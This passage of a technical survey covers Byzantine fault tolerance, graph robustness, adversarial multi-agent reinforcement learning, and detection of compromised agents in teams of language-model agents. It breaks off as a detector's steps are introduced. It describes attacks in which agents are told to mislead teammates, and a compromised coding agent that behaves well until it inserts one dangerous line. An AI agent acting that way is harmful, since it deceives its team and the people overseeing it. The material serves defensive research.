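In PBFT (Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance), which Castro and Liskov published in 1999, a leader proposes a decision and the agents vote on it twice, each time by sending a message to every other agent. A vote passes once an agent holds n − f matching messages. No rival proposal can pass the first vote, because its supporters would have to include an honest agent that had already voted for the original. The second vote ensures that if the leader fails, its successor will find evidence of the decision and cannot get a different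 one accepted.

In HotStuff, each agent sends its vote only to the leader, as a partial signature. The leader can combine 2f + 1 of these into one short signature, called a threshold signature, which proves to everyone that the vote passed. A compromised leader cannot forge this proof, because compromised agents can supply at most f partial signatures. The table shows the number of messages needed for one decision when the leader is honest. HotStuff's total includes three rounds of voting, an opening report from each agent and a closing announcement.

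| Messages | Formula | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange in which everyone writes to everyone | n(n−1) | 9,900 | 999,000 |
| One exchange through a leader | 2(n−1) | 198 | 1,998 |
| A decision with PBFT | 2n(n−1) | 19,800 | 1,998,000 |
| A decision with HotStuff | 8(n−1) | 792 | 7,992 |

The difference is greater when the leader fails. A new PBFT leader has to send every other agent the reports of n − f agents, and each report may contain n − f signed votes. That can total about 444,000 signatures with 100 agents and 444 million with 1,000. A new HotStuff leader needs no more messages than the old one did, which makes frequent leader changes practical. According to *Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022), HotStuff changes its leader for every decision, while PBFT keeps its leader as long as possible.

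HotStuff is consistent with the Dolev–Reischuk bound, which concerns the worst case. If 333 compromised leaders among 1,000 agents led in succession, HotStuff could use about 2.7 million messages before an honest leader completed a decision. It also needs one more round of voting than PBFT, which *Fast-HotStuff* (2020) describes as part of the trade-off for changing leaders with fewer messages. Both protocols depend on time limits to detect a stalled leader. *Sharpedo* (2026) points out that if messages keep arriving later than HotStuff's limit, the agents replace one leader after another and never decide anything. An attacker who can slow the network can therefore stop the group from deciding but cannot make honest agents reach different decisions.

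Early protocols for reaching agreement when some machines are compromised were meant for groups of four or seven machines. Yin and colleagues ran the HotStuff protocol on more than 100 machines and found its speed comparable to that of BFT-SMaRt, a mature system based on PBFT.

The messages in the table are votes and signatures that ordinary code can check, so even two million of them use no tokens. The models use tokens only to decide how to vote, and this use grows linearly with the number of agents. If 1,000 agents each read a proposed change of 2,000 tokens, they use two million tokens under either protocol. If the models also exchange arguments in text, every message uses tokens. Only experiments can show whether their votes are useful.

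A third approach is to let a randomly chosen committee decide for everyone. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents form the committee, exchange one round of messages among themselves and then each report the result to the other 900, who accept the majority answer. This takes 99,900 messages, compared with 999,000 if all 1,000 agents exchange one round. The Dolev–Reischuk bound does not rule out this saving because the committee is chosen at random, but the guarantee then holds only with some probability.

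Suppose 200 of the 1,000 agents are compromised. A committee of 100 can withstand 33 compromised members, so it fails if the draw includes 34 or more. The chance of drawing exactly j compromised agents is C(200, j) × C(800, 100 − j) / C(1000, 100). Summing from j = 34 gives about 0.037%, or one draw in 2,700. That may be acceptable for a single decision, but if the system draws a new committee for each of 1,000 decisions, the chance that at least one fails is about 31%. A committee of 200 reduces the risk to about one in 3.7 million per draw and takes 199,800 messages.

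The risk that a randomly drawn committee fails depends heavily on how far the compromised share is below one third. With 300 compromised agents out of 1,000, the full group is still within its limit, but a committee of 100 fails in about 21% of draws. The calculation assumes that the attacker chose its targets before the draw. If the members' names are public and they serve for a long time, an attacker needs to compromise only 34 committee members instead of 334 agents in the full group. Algorand, a blockchain protocol designed by Chen and Micali, addresses this by letting each member learn privately that it has been selected and reveal this only when it sends its message.

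### Agreement when agents hear only from their neighbours

All the protocols above allow any agent to write to any other, or at least to any agent that may become the leader. In a sparser communication graph, agents can use a filtering rule called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced). Each agent holds a number, such as an estimate of how risky a change is, and F is the number of compromised neighbours it should be able to withstand. In every round, the agent collects its neighbours' numbers and discards the F highest of those above its own and the F lowest of those below its own. If there are fewer than F on either side, it discards all the numbers on that side. Its new number is a weighted average of the remaining ones and its own.

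Suppose F = 1 and an agent holding 50 receives 40, 48, 55 and 900. It discards 40 and 900, then averages 48 and 55 with its own 50, using equal weights, to get 51. The agent does not need to know which neighbour is compromised or what the rest of the graph looks like. The rule takes very little computation, and the number of messages per round grows with the number of links instead of n².

Whether the honest agents converge depends on the graph, and having many links does not guarantee it. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) gives a counterexample, illustrated here with two teams of 50 agents. Each agent is linked to everyone on its own team and to exactly one agent on the other. Every agent therefore has degree 50, and an attacker would have to remove 50 agents to disconnect the graph. But if one team starts at 0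 and the other at 100, each agent with F = 1 receives one value that differs from its own and discards it, so the teams stay at 0 and 100 forever, even if no agent is compromised.

A property called r-robustness excludes such deadlocks. A group of agents is r-reachable if at least one member has at least r neighbours outside the group. A graph is r-robust if, in every pair of non-empty groups with no members in common, at least one group is r-reachable. The two-team graph is only 1-robust, because no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own team.

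If every honest agent has at most F compromised neighbours and the graph is (2F + 1)-robust, W-MSR makes the honest agents converge on one number within the range of their starting values. The argument compares the honest agents that currently hold the highest number with those that hold the lowest. Robustness guarantees that one of these groups has a member with at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside the group. If that member is in the highest group, at most F of those neighbours are compromised, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower numbers. The agent discards at most F lower numbers, so at least one remains and lowers its average. Compromised agents cannot push the average below the honest range, because a number below that range could survive the filter only if at least F + 1 neighbours were compromised. The full proof uses this to show that the gap between the highest and lowest honest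 numbers steadily narrows.

The honest agents approach a common number but may never hold exactly the same one. If their estimates start between 40 and 60, an attacker may still influence where in that range they end up. The W-MSR theorem also covers fewer compromised agents, at most 24 out of 100 compared with 33 for the agreement protocols PBFT and HotStuff, because no graph of n agents can be more than n/2-robust (rounded up).

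The limit rises if compromised agents have to send the same number to all their neighbours. Researchers call such agents malicious instead of Byzantine. A shared message board that shows every reader the same posts would be one way to impose this restriction. *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (Lee and Panagou, 2025) explains that, for malicious agents, a related property called (r, s)-robustness determines exactly when W-MSR works. It requires at least s agents across the two groups to have r neighbours outside their own group, unless every member of one group does. With the right graph, W-MSR can withstand 49 malicious agents out of 100.

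### Checking whether a given graph is robust

The obvious way to check r-robustness is to go through all pairs of groups. Each agent can be in the first group, the second or neither, which gives 3ⁿ arrangements. Removing those with an empty group and counting each pair only once leaves (3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1)/2 pairs. That is 966 for 7 agents and about 1.74 billion for 20. At a billion pairs a second, 20 agents would take about two seconds and 40 agents about 190 years.

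Zhang and colleagues proved that the check is coNP-complete for every r from 2 upwards. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the proof is a pair of groups that are both not r-reachable. The coNP-complete problems are the hardest in coNP, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would imply that P = NP. Checking 1-robustness is easy because it only means that the graph is connected.

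The proof turns a logic problem known to be hard into a question about graphs. The logic problem is to decide, given a list of clauses that each have three terms such as "x", "y" and "not z", whether some choice of true and false values gives every clause at least one true term and at least one false one. For any such list, Zhang and colleagues build a graph with two large blocks of agents, called True and False. Within each block, all agents are linked to one another. For each variable x, they add one agent for "x" and one for "not x", and link both to each block. They also add a small cluster of agents for each clause.

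Suppose this graph is split in two so that no agent has more than one neighbour on the other side. The split cannot divide a block, because some member would then have several neighbours on the other side. The links force x and "not x" onto opposite sides, one with the True block and one with the False block, so the split assigns a value to every variable. The clusters are connected so that the three terms of a clause cannot all be on the same side. Such a split therefore exists exactly when the logic problem has a solution.

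This nearly proves the case r = 2, but the definition of robustness allows some agents to be in neither group. The proof therefore joins three copies of the graph at their blocks, which guarantees that at least one copy is split entirely between the two groups. Zhang and colleagues extend the construction to higher r. They also show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate a graph's robustness to within a factor smaller than two.

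Exact checks are still possible for small systems. *Determining r-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Usevitch and Panagou, 2018) describes the two groups with 2n yes-or-no variables and uses a standard solver to find the pair whose members have the fewest neighbours outside their own group. The solver splits the problem into smaller ones and skips any that cannot improve on the best pair found so far. In tests with up to 30 agents, the time still grew exponentially, but above 8 agents the solver was faster on average than checking every pair. Its advantage comes entirely from skipping subproblems, because in the worst case it would examine 4ⁿ of them, which is more than the number of pairs.

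In a longer paper, *Determining r- and (r, s)-Robustness of Digraphs Using Mixed Integer Linear Programming*, Usevitch and Panagou (2019) tested 16,800 random graphs of 7 to 25 agents, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Finding r never exceeded the limit. Finding both r and s exceeded it for 62 graphs, all of which had at least 21 agents and an 80% probability of each possible link. The solver raises a guaranteed lower bound as it works, so a designer who doesn't need the exact value can stop it once the bound is high enough for the expected number of compromised agents. The paper also gives two simpler programs with n variables each, one that produces only a lower bound and one that produces only an upper bound.

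For larger graphs, *A Sample-Based Algorithm for Approximately Testing r-Robustness of a Digraph* (Yi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows a margin of error, εn. Its method draws a random sample of agents and tries every way of dividing the sample into two groups and a remainder. For each division, it assigns the other agents according to their links with the sample, corrects likely mistakes and checks whether the resulting groups violate robustness. It always accepts a graph that is (r + εn)-robust and, with a chosen probability, rejects one that is not r-robust. It may accept or reject a graph that is r-robust but not (r + εn)-robust. The method assumes that every agent receives messages from more than 2r + εn others. For a fixed ε, the running time grows only linearly with the number of links.

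The fixed part of that running time is very large, however. Yi and colleagues tested graphs of 200 agents with ε = 0.15, a margin of 30 levels of robustness. Their formula requires a sample of about 2,300, more than ten times the number of agents, for a two-thirds chance of catching a bad graph. They used a sample of 9, so the guarantee no longer applies. The program correctly rejected most of the graphs within 30 seconds and failed on one. As tested, the method can find weaknesses in a graph of this size but cannot certify that there are none.

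### Building a graph with known robustness

A designer who can choose the links can use a graph already proven to be robust, instead of checking its robustness afterwards. In *r-Robustness and (r, s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs*, Usevitch and Panagou (2017) arrange the agents in a ring, where each receives messages from the k agents before it. They proved that this graph is r-robust, where r is k/2 rounded up, however many agents there are. To withstand one compromised neighbour, a graph must be 3-robust, so in this design each agent must receive messages from five others. Each added agent therefore adds five one-way links, and a thousand agents need 5,000, compared with 999,000 if every agent receives messages from every other.

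The saving depends on a fixed number of compromised neighbours. If the attacker controls a fixed share of the agents, each agent needs a larger neighbourhood to make it unlikely that too many of its neighbours are compromised. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are compromised, at random positions around the ring. With k = 101, the graph can withstand up to 25 compromised agents in each neighbourhood, and the probability that no honest agent has more than 25 is over 99%. This takes 101,000 one-way links, about a tenth of the maximum.

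Fewer links also make information spread more slowly. With k = 5, a change in one agent's number can move at most five places per round, so it takes 200 rounds to influence all 1,000 agents. In those rounds the agents send a million messages, about as many as if every agent messaged every other agent once. With k = 101, it takes 10 rounds and again about a million messages. The ring needs fewer connections and gives each agent less to read at once, but it doesn't reduce total communication if the whole group has to converge.

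Random graphs spread information faster. Zhang and colleagues studied graphs in which each possible link exists independently with probability p. As the number of agents grows, almost all such graphs become r-robust at the same value of p at which every agent has at least r links, roughly (ln n + (r − 1) ln ln n)/n. For 1,000 agents and r = 3, this corresponds to about 11 links per agent on average and 5,400 in total, and a message can cross such a graph in a few rounds. However, the theorem is a result about the limit, so it does not guarantee that a particular graph of 1,000 agents is 3-robust. Confirming that still requires the coNP-complete check.

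Lee and Panagou found the minimum number of links a graph needs for the greatest possible robustness. For 300 agents, the table compares their construction with the ring and with a graph that links every pair of agents. Each two-way link carries two messages per round.

| Graph of 300 agents | Robustness | Compromised neighbours it can withstand | Messages per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, k = 5 | 3 | 1 | 1,500 |
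| Ring, k = 101 | 51 | 25 | 30,300 |
| Fewest links for the greatest robustness | 150 | 74 | 67,202 |
| Every possible link | 150 | 74 | 89,700 |

The construction needs 33,601 two-way links, a quarter fewer than the 44,850 in a complete graph, but the number still grows quadratically with the number of agents. The version that withstands the largest number of malicious agents needs only 75 fewer links than the complete graph. Designers who want the greatest possible resistance therefore need a nearly complete graph, and they can remove many links only if they can assume that a smaller share of agents will be compromised.

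If a graph has the fewest possible links, losing one can also prevent agreement. In simulations with 49 and 50 agents, the honest agents converged as the theorems predict, with 12 or 24 malicious agents depending on the construction. Lee and Panagou then removed a single link from graphs of 9 and 10 agents, and the honest agents in these examples no longer converged. Agents crash and connections drop in working systems, so a designer would need to add links beyond the minimum.

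Extra links can help an attacker too. Zhang and colleagues apply the idea of reachable groups to contagion, in which an agent becomes infected once r of its neighbours are infected. If every group of up to n − m agents is r-reachable, any m infected agents will eventually infect all the others. But in the two-team graph, an infection that spreads only to agents with two infected neighbours can spread through one whole team and never reach the other, because no agent has more than one link to the other team. The same lack of links prevents the honest agents in that graph from agreeing.

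## Training agents against attackers: theorems and experiments

The filtering rule W-MSR works because the agents exchange numbers, so each agent can discard the most extreme ones it receives. No comparable rule exists for deciding whether a teammate's code is safe to merge, or whether a robot should follow its neighbour. Developers can instead train agents against attackers until the agents learn to cope. This mostly requires training samples, computing time and tokens that the developer uses once, in advance.

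### Practising against the worst attacker

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and learns to favour actions that lead to a high total reward. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents at once and usually models their interaction as a Markov game. At each step, the game is in some state and every agent picks an action. Their combined actions, called the joint action, determine the rewards and the probabilities of the next state.

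Adversarial training adds an attacker who controls some of the agents and gains whatever the team loses. Let π be the team's policies, C the set of compromised agents, α the attacker's policy and J(π, α, C) the team's average total reward. The developer's max-min problem is to find the π that maximizes the minimum of J(π, α, C) over all α. The usual method trains the attacker and the team in turn, each against the current version of the other.

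The developer does not know which agents an attacker will compromise. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) therefore takes the minimum reward for each possible set C of compromised agents, averages these minimums, and adds the reward the team earns when nobody attacks. A team can score well on this average even if a few of the sets would make it fail.

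Adding agents increases both the number of joint actions and the number of sets of agents an attacker can choose. If each agent has 5 actions, 10 agents have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions, and each additional agent multiplies that number by five. An attacker can choose 5 agents out of 100 in 75,287,520 ways, so 1,000 practice runs against each set would take about 75 billion runs.

If the agents are interchangeable, the sets of five are equivalent and the developer can train against just one set. If the agents differ, the developer can build a damaging set by adding one agent at a time, always the one that hurts the team most. This takes 100 + 99 + 98 + 97 + 96 = 490 trials instead of 75 million, but it can miss a damaging set whose members do little harm separately.

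Mean-field methods apply the same idea to joint actions. Each agent responds only to the proportion of the others taking each action. With five actions, four numbers describe those proportions, however many agents there are. In a population of 1,000, one compromised agent can shift a proportion by at most 0.1 percentage points, and 100 compromised agents can shift it by at most 10. This limit on compromised agents' influence disappears when agents depend on particular teammates, as a reviewer depends on the worker whose code it reads.

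### How many samples the theorems require

A sample is one use of a simulator. The learning program chooses a state and a joint action, and the simulator returns a possible next state. Since the agents may have different goals, the program usually looks for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a plan that recommends an action to each agent, where no agent could gain more than a small amount, ε, by ignoring its recommendations.

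In ordinary Markov games, researchers had already found methods that need far fewer samples than there are joint actions. These methods simulate only the joint actions that the agents' current policies produce, and each agent learns about its own actions from the results. The problem is harder in robust games, where each agent judges a plan by its worst return across all environments within a radius ρ of the simulator. With ρ = 0.2, up to 20% of the probability may shift from the outcomes that the simulator predicts to worse ones.

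An earlier method, by Shi, Mazumdar, Chi and Wierman, allowed a separate deviation for every joint action and estimated each outcome, so the number of samples it needed grew exponentially with the number of agents. Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, removed this growth by changing the model of uncertainty. With what they call a fictitious uncertainty set, each agent first averages over what the others are likely to do and then allows for a deviation from that average. With ten agents and five actions each, an agent considers five possible deviations in each state instead of 9,765,625.

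For the same ρ, the fictitious set is at least as pessimistic as the standard one because it averages over the other agents' behavior before taking the worst case. Suppose ρ is 0.5 and the other agents are equally likely to cause a failure, worth 0, or a success, worth 1. If the agent finds the worst value for each case separately, it gets 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25. If it averages first, it expects success half the time, and the environment can take away all of that half, leaving 0.

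*Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) proved that the standard set does not require exponentially many samples either. The method works backwards from the last step of the game. For each state, the agents play many rounds. In each round, every agent draws an action from its current probabilities, and the simulator returns a batch of possible next states for that one joint action. Each agent computes its own worst case from the batch and adjusts the probability of the action it took. All the agents share the batch, so adding an agent does not make it larger.

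In the table, S is the number of states, H the number of steps in a game, Aᵢ the number of actions of agent i, and A\* the largest Aᵢ. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ. The formulas leave out constants and logarithms.

| Method | What the deviation applies to | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Shi, Mazumdar, Chi and Wierman | Each joint action | S H³ D (A₁ × … × Aₙ) / ε² |
| Shi and colleagues | Each agent's own action, averaged over the others | S H⁶ D (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / ε⁴ |
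| Wang | Each joint action | S H⁵ D⁴ A\* / ε⁴ |

Halving ε multiplies the number of samples by 16 in the two newer methods. In Wang's method, for example, the number of rounds and the size of each batch both grow as 1/ε². Each round needs a batch of next states, rather than the single one that an ordinary game needs, because the worst case depends on the whole range of outcomes.

Wang's theorem includes the constants needed to work out an example. Suppose a game has 100 states, 10 steps and 5 actions per agent, with rewards of up to 1 per step, ρ = 0.2, and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the highest possible return. The table shows how many samples Wang's method uses to succeed with 95% probability. For comparison, it also shows how many samples it would take to try every joint action once in every state at every step except the last. Even that many would be too few to estimate the outcomes.

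| Agents | Every joint action once | Wang's method |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 × 10⁹ | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| 20 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 5.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| 100 | 7.1 × 10⁷² | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 1,000 | 8.4 × 10⁷⁰¹ | 6.3 × 10¹⁴ |

Going from 10 agents to 1,000 raises the number of samples by only 29%. But 4.9 × 10¹⁴ samples would take about 15 years at a million per second, and the game is far simpler than most real tasks. Without uncertainty, the same method needs about 3.1 × 10¹¹ samples, so robustness multiplies the number of samples by about 1,570, whatever the number of agents. The computation in each round also grows linearly with the number of agents, because each agent has to process the batch.

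These sample counts are sufficient but may not be necessary. The best lower bound that Wang cites, for a somewhat different sampling scheme, is about 2.5 million samples in this example, ignoring its constant. A better method might therefore need far fewer samples.

The number of states can be a bigger obstacle than the number of agents, because the number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of states, S, which is enormous for a language-model agent. Gai and Shi (2026), in *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games*, replace S with d, the number of features that describe a state and an agent's own action. Their bound is H⁹d³/ε⁴ samples, again omitting constants and logarithms, and it holds even with infinitely many states. It assumes that rewards and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of those features, which is a strong assumption for agents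 that read and write text.

### What the theorems cover if a teammate is malicious

The robust games above protect against an environment that differs from the simulator by at most ρ. A malicious teammate can exceed that limit. In the coding team, suppose an honest reviewer rejects a dangerous line 95% of the time and a compromised one always approves it. This moves 95% of the probability from one outcome to the other, so ρ would have to be at least 0.95. With ρ that large, the differences in future reward that an agent can see between its actions shrink to at most 5% of their full range. At ρ = 1, the environment can always produce the worst state, so the agent can only compare actions by their immediate reward.

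Other theorems model the attacker as a separate player. *Learning Equilibria in Adversarial Team Markov Games* (Kalogiannis, Yan and Panageas, 2024) studies a team with a shared reward and one adversary that gains what the team loses. Its method learns an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the number of states, 1/ε and the sum of the players' action counts. Each player sees only the state and its own reward, but the players have to take turns updating their policies.

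At such an equilibrium, no change in the adversary's behaviour can reduce the team's payoff by more than ε. This worst-case guarantee covers arbitrary malice, but only by an adversary whose identity is fixed in advance. If any 5 of 100 agents might be compromised, the team needs policies that work against all 75 million possible coalitions, and the theorem does not provide them. The equilibrium may also give the team a low payoff. *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* (Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that finding the team's best equilibrium is NP-hard even with a single adversary.

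Hollender and colleagues also examined several adversaries who act independently, in games where each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-player games. They proved that finding a very precise equilibrium is as hard as any problem in the class CLS, whose hardest problems have no known polynomial-time method. A simple method finds an approximate equilibrium in time that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the allowed error. Each additional correct digit therefore multiplies the running time by 100, which makes the method practical only for moderate precision. Developers seldom know the payoffs accurately enough to need more.

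### Training with and without attackers

Experiments on adversarial training long predate today's language-model agents and mostly used small teams in games. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* has one of the clearer comparisons of cost. Several of the methods it tested, including M3DDPG from 2019, treat every teammate as a potential attacker. This avoids listing coalitions of attackers, but can make the agents too pessimistic to cooperate well. Other methods train against many different coalitions. The paper puts Yuan and colleagues' 2023 method, which evolves its attackers, in this group and argues that such methods often spend too little time on each coalition to produce strong attackers.

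The paper's own method, MIR3, trains without any attackers. It subtracts from the team's reward a penalty proportional to the mutual information between what the agents have observed and what they do. Mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is high if a robot copies its neighbours closely, in which case one compromised neighbour can mislead it. The penalty encourages agents to rely on their observations only as far as the task requires. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the penalised reward is a lower bound on the max-min objective. That objective averages over coalitions, so the proof does not guarantee a good result against each of them.

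The table shows seconds per training cycle for four agents in the strategy game StarCraft II and for ten simulated robots learning to gather in one place. The percentages are the extra time compared with MADDPG, a standard training method with no defence.

| Method | StarCraft, 4 agents | Overhead | Robots, 10 agents | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG, no defence | 0.28 | – | 0.61 | – |
| MIR3, no attackers | 0.31 | 11% | 0.63 | 3% |
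| ERNIE | 0.40 | 43% | 1.57 | 157% |
| M3DDPG | 0.41 | 46% | 2.16 | 254% |
| ROM-Q | 0.42 | 50% | 2.43 | 298% |
| ROMAX | 0.48 | 71% | 2.82 | 362% |

The four methods that model attackers took much longer for the ten robots, but the two tasks differ in more than team size, so the table does not show how the overhead grows with the number of agents. The StarCraft times also varied by 0.1 seconds or more, so the differences in that column are uncertain.

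Each defence was tested by fixing the team's policies and training a new attacker against them. MIR3 held up better than the alternatives in six StarCraft tasks. On ten real robots in a two-metre-square arena, it earned 14.29% more reward than the best alternative. Performance collapsed when the penalty was too strong for the agents to use what they had observed, so its strength has to be set carefully. According to the paper, ordinary max-min training should do better when only one or a few coalitions are possible.

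The number of coalitions also increases the computation needed for testing. With one compromised agent, the researchers attacked through each agent in turn, but with two they tested only five randomly chosen cases. A small random sample can be enough if dangerous coalitions are common. If 1% of coalitions would defeat the team, 299 random draws have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, however many agents there are. But if only ten of the 75 million coalitions are dangerous, that many draws will almost certainly miss them all.

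### Learning which teammates to trust

Agents could also work out during a task which agents are compromised. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) gives each agent a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial, that stays the same throughout a practice run. The other agents estimate this type from their observations and update their estimates by Bayes' rule.

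Suppose an agent initially assigns a 10% probability to a teammate being compromised. The teammate then takes an action that compromised agents take 80% of the time and honest ones 10% of the time. The probability rises to 47%, and after a second such action to 88%. The agent can keep cooperating with the teammates it trusts, whereas if it used only the initial 10%, it would have to be equally cautious with all of them.

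Li and colleagues proved that, given enough time, policies that use these updated beliefs do at least as well against the worst attacker as policies that use only the initial ones. In their experiments, which included StarCraft II and a food-gathering game, policies that used updated beliefs also did better than earlier methods. The proof relies on the beliefs eventually becoming correct, which may take too long if a single action can do the damage. For example, a compromised coding agent could behave perfectly until it adds one dangerous line of code.

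The experiments assumed one attacker, who controlled one agent in each run. If at most one of 100 agents is compromised, a defender has 101 possibilities to weigh, but if up to five are compromised, it has more than 79 million. Tracking a separate probability of compromise for each agent would take only 100 numbers, but it would ignore evidence that particular agents are working together.

### Attackers the agents have not met

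Training against one attacker may teach agents to beat only that attacker. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate this with a robot walking east while an attacker controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north during training, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. The researchers trained simulated robots against either one attacker or a population of attackers, choosing one at random for each practice run. Robots trained against a population were more robust in every environment tested, while new attackers could exploit the robots trained against only one.

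The early study by Vinitsky and colleagues trained a single learner, not a team. With a fixed number of practice runs, each of k attackers gets only 1/k of them, so the researchers expected diminishing returns from larger populations. Giving every attacker as much practice as a lone attacker would get multiplies the number of runs by k. If k has to grow in proportion to the number of possible coalitions, that number again determines how much computation training needs.

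*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* found a similar weakness in teams in its robot and StarCraft tests. The defences it compared with MIR3 worked against the disturbances used in their training, but attackers trained afterwards could easily defeat them. Results against a newly trained attacker are therefore better evidence of robustness than results against the attackers used in training.

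Even then, the tester may not have found the strongest attack. A worst attack on fixed policies always exists, but finding it is a separate learning problem. When several compromised agents each see only part of the situation, this becomes a decentralised planning problem. Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that decentralised planning is NEXP-complete with as few as two agents, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every case. A measured success rate against trained attackers therefore gives only statistical assurance, unless a separate proof covers all attacks.

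### Tokens spent on learning a communication structure

Developers can also train the links between language-model agents and leave the models unchanged. *Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* gives each possible link an adjustable probability of being active. The agents answer practice questions using randomly drawn links, and training raises the probabilities of links that tend to lead to correct answers. Some agents are told to give wrong answers and mislead the others, who do not know which agents are misleading them. In an example with six agents, the trained structure cut off messages from the misleading agents to the honest ones.

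Most of the computation goes into choosing good practice questions. The team answers each candidate question under several versions of the structure. If all versions get it right or all get it wrong, the question doesn't show which links to keep. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-nano, a small and now old model, on multiple-choice exam questions. Half the agents in the six-agent team were misleading, compared with a third in the larger teams.

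| | 6 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens for choosing questions | 0.8 million | 2.8 million | 13.0 million |
| Tokens for training the links | 0.12 million | 0.20 million | 0.60 million |
| Accuracy, untrained | 75.7% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy, random questions | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy, chosen questions | 78.3% | 78.1% | 80.9% |

With 20 agents, the team trained on chosen questions was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the untrained team. This could be chance, because the researchers ran that training only five times and accuracy typically varied by about two points between runs. The evidence was stronger for six agents solving school mathematics problems under attack, where training on chosen questions produced a statistically significant gain over training on random ones.

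Training also reduced the system's token use by removing links. The untrained team of 20 agents used 7.4 million tokens to answer the 153 test questions, and the team trained on chosen questions used 3.6 million. At that rate, it would take about 550 questions for the saving to offset the 13.6 million tokens used for choosing and training. A team trained on random questions used 3.4 million tokens on the test and would offset the much smaller number used in its training after about 23 questions. Choosing the training questions is therefore worth the extra tokens only if it improves accuracy.

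Choosing questions took 0.8 million tokens with 6 agents and 13.0 million with 20, an increase by a factor of 16.25. If token use is proportional to a power of n, the number of agents, that power is ln(13.0/0.8) / ln(20/6), or about 2.3. According to the paper, the power should be between 2 and 3 if the number of versions of the structure grows in proportion to the team, because each run uses between n and n² tokens. The experiments used 6, 10 and 15 versions. With 20 versions for 20 agents, choosing questions would have taken about 17.3 million tokens, and the power would have been about 2.6.

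The value of 2.3 therefore partly reflects a choice by the researchers, and it was fitted to three team sizes with different shares of misleading agents. The estimate for 1,000 agents is 33 billion tokens if token use grows with the square of the number of agents, and 1.6 trillion if it grows with the cube. A developer planning for 1,000 agents would learn more from one measurement at 100 agents than from a more careful fit to these three points.

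The misleading agents followed fixed instructions and kept the same positions throughout each experiment, so the program could learn to ignore those positions. If an attacker later compromised an agent that the structure treats as reliable, the links would still carry its messages to the others. The experiments do not measure protection against attackers who compromise new agents or adapt to the new structure.

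Training the language models themselves against attackers could prepare them for more varied attacks, but it would use many more tokens. The untrained team of 20 used about 48,000 tokens to answer one test question. If training took 10,000 practice runs of that length, it would use about 480 million tokens, not counting the computation needed to update the models. Training the links took only 20 practice questions, because the program adjusted 400 probabilities instead of billions of model parameters.

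### From small teams to large ones

Training would take much less computation if a developer could train a small team and then copy its agents. Whether this works depends partly on what the agents have learned. A table of link probabilities for 10 agents has 100 entries and none for an eleventh agent, and the researchers trained each team size separately. A robot's policy is easier to copy because it depends on what that robot observes. However, the ten robots in the MIR3 experiment had trained as a team of ten, so their success is little evidence of how copies would perform in a team of a hundred.

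Attacks in a large team can differ from those in a small one even when the same share of agents is compromised. An honest agent that trains in a team of ten with one attacker never sees two compromised teammates support each other's false reports. In a team of 100 with ten attackers, several attackers may surround it and tell the same lie. Training in small teams would have to include such local majorities, for instance by compromising four of the ten agents in some runs, even if the developer expects only 10% of the full system to be compromised.

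Mean-field methods offer a better chance of transfer when each agent responds only to the proportions in the whole population, because those can be the same in small and large teams. Random variations are larger in small teams, however, so agents trained in them may become more cautious than a large team requires. Transfer is harder with specialised agents, since a larger system may add roles and dependencies that did not exist in training. For example, a team trained only with compromised workers has had no practice in handling a compromised coordinator.

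## Experiments with graph-based detection of compromised agents

A developer can train a separate program, called a detector, to read agents' messages and identify the compromised agents, without changing the agents themselves as adversarial training does. Many detectors for language-model teams are graph neural networks, which need very little computation compared with the agents they monitor. In studies from 2025 and 2026, with teams of up to 80 agents, these detectors usually slowed the spread of an attack considerably. In a much larger system, errors are likely to be a bigger problem than running time, because even a low rate of false alarms would cut off many uncompromised agents.

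### How a graph neural network finds suspects

A graph neural network gives every agent a list of numbers, called a vector, and updates it in layers. Each layer combines an agent's vector with those of the agents that send it messages. Suppose A writes to B, B writes to C, and each vector is a single number, starting at 1 for A and 0 for B and C. If each layer moves an agent's number halfway towards that of the agent that writes to it, the first layer gives B 0.5 and leaves C at 0. The second gives B 0.75 and C 0.25, so C's number now depends on A, which never wrote to C. In a real network, the vectors contain hundreds of numbers, and training determines how to combine them.

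Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, used such a network to check a team after every round of discussion. The check has four steps:

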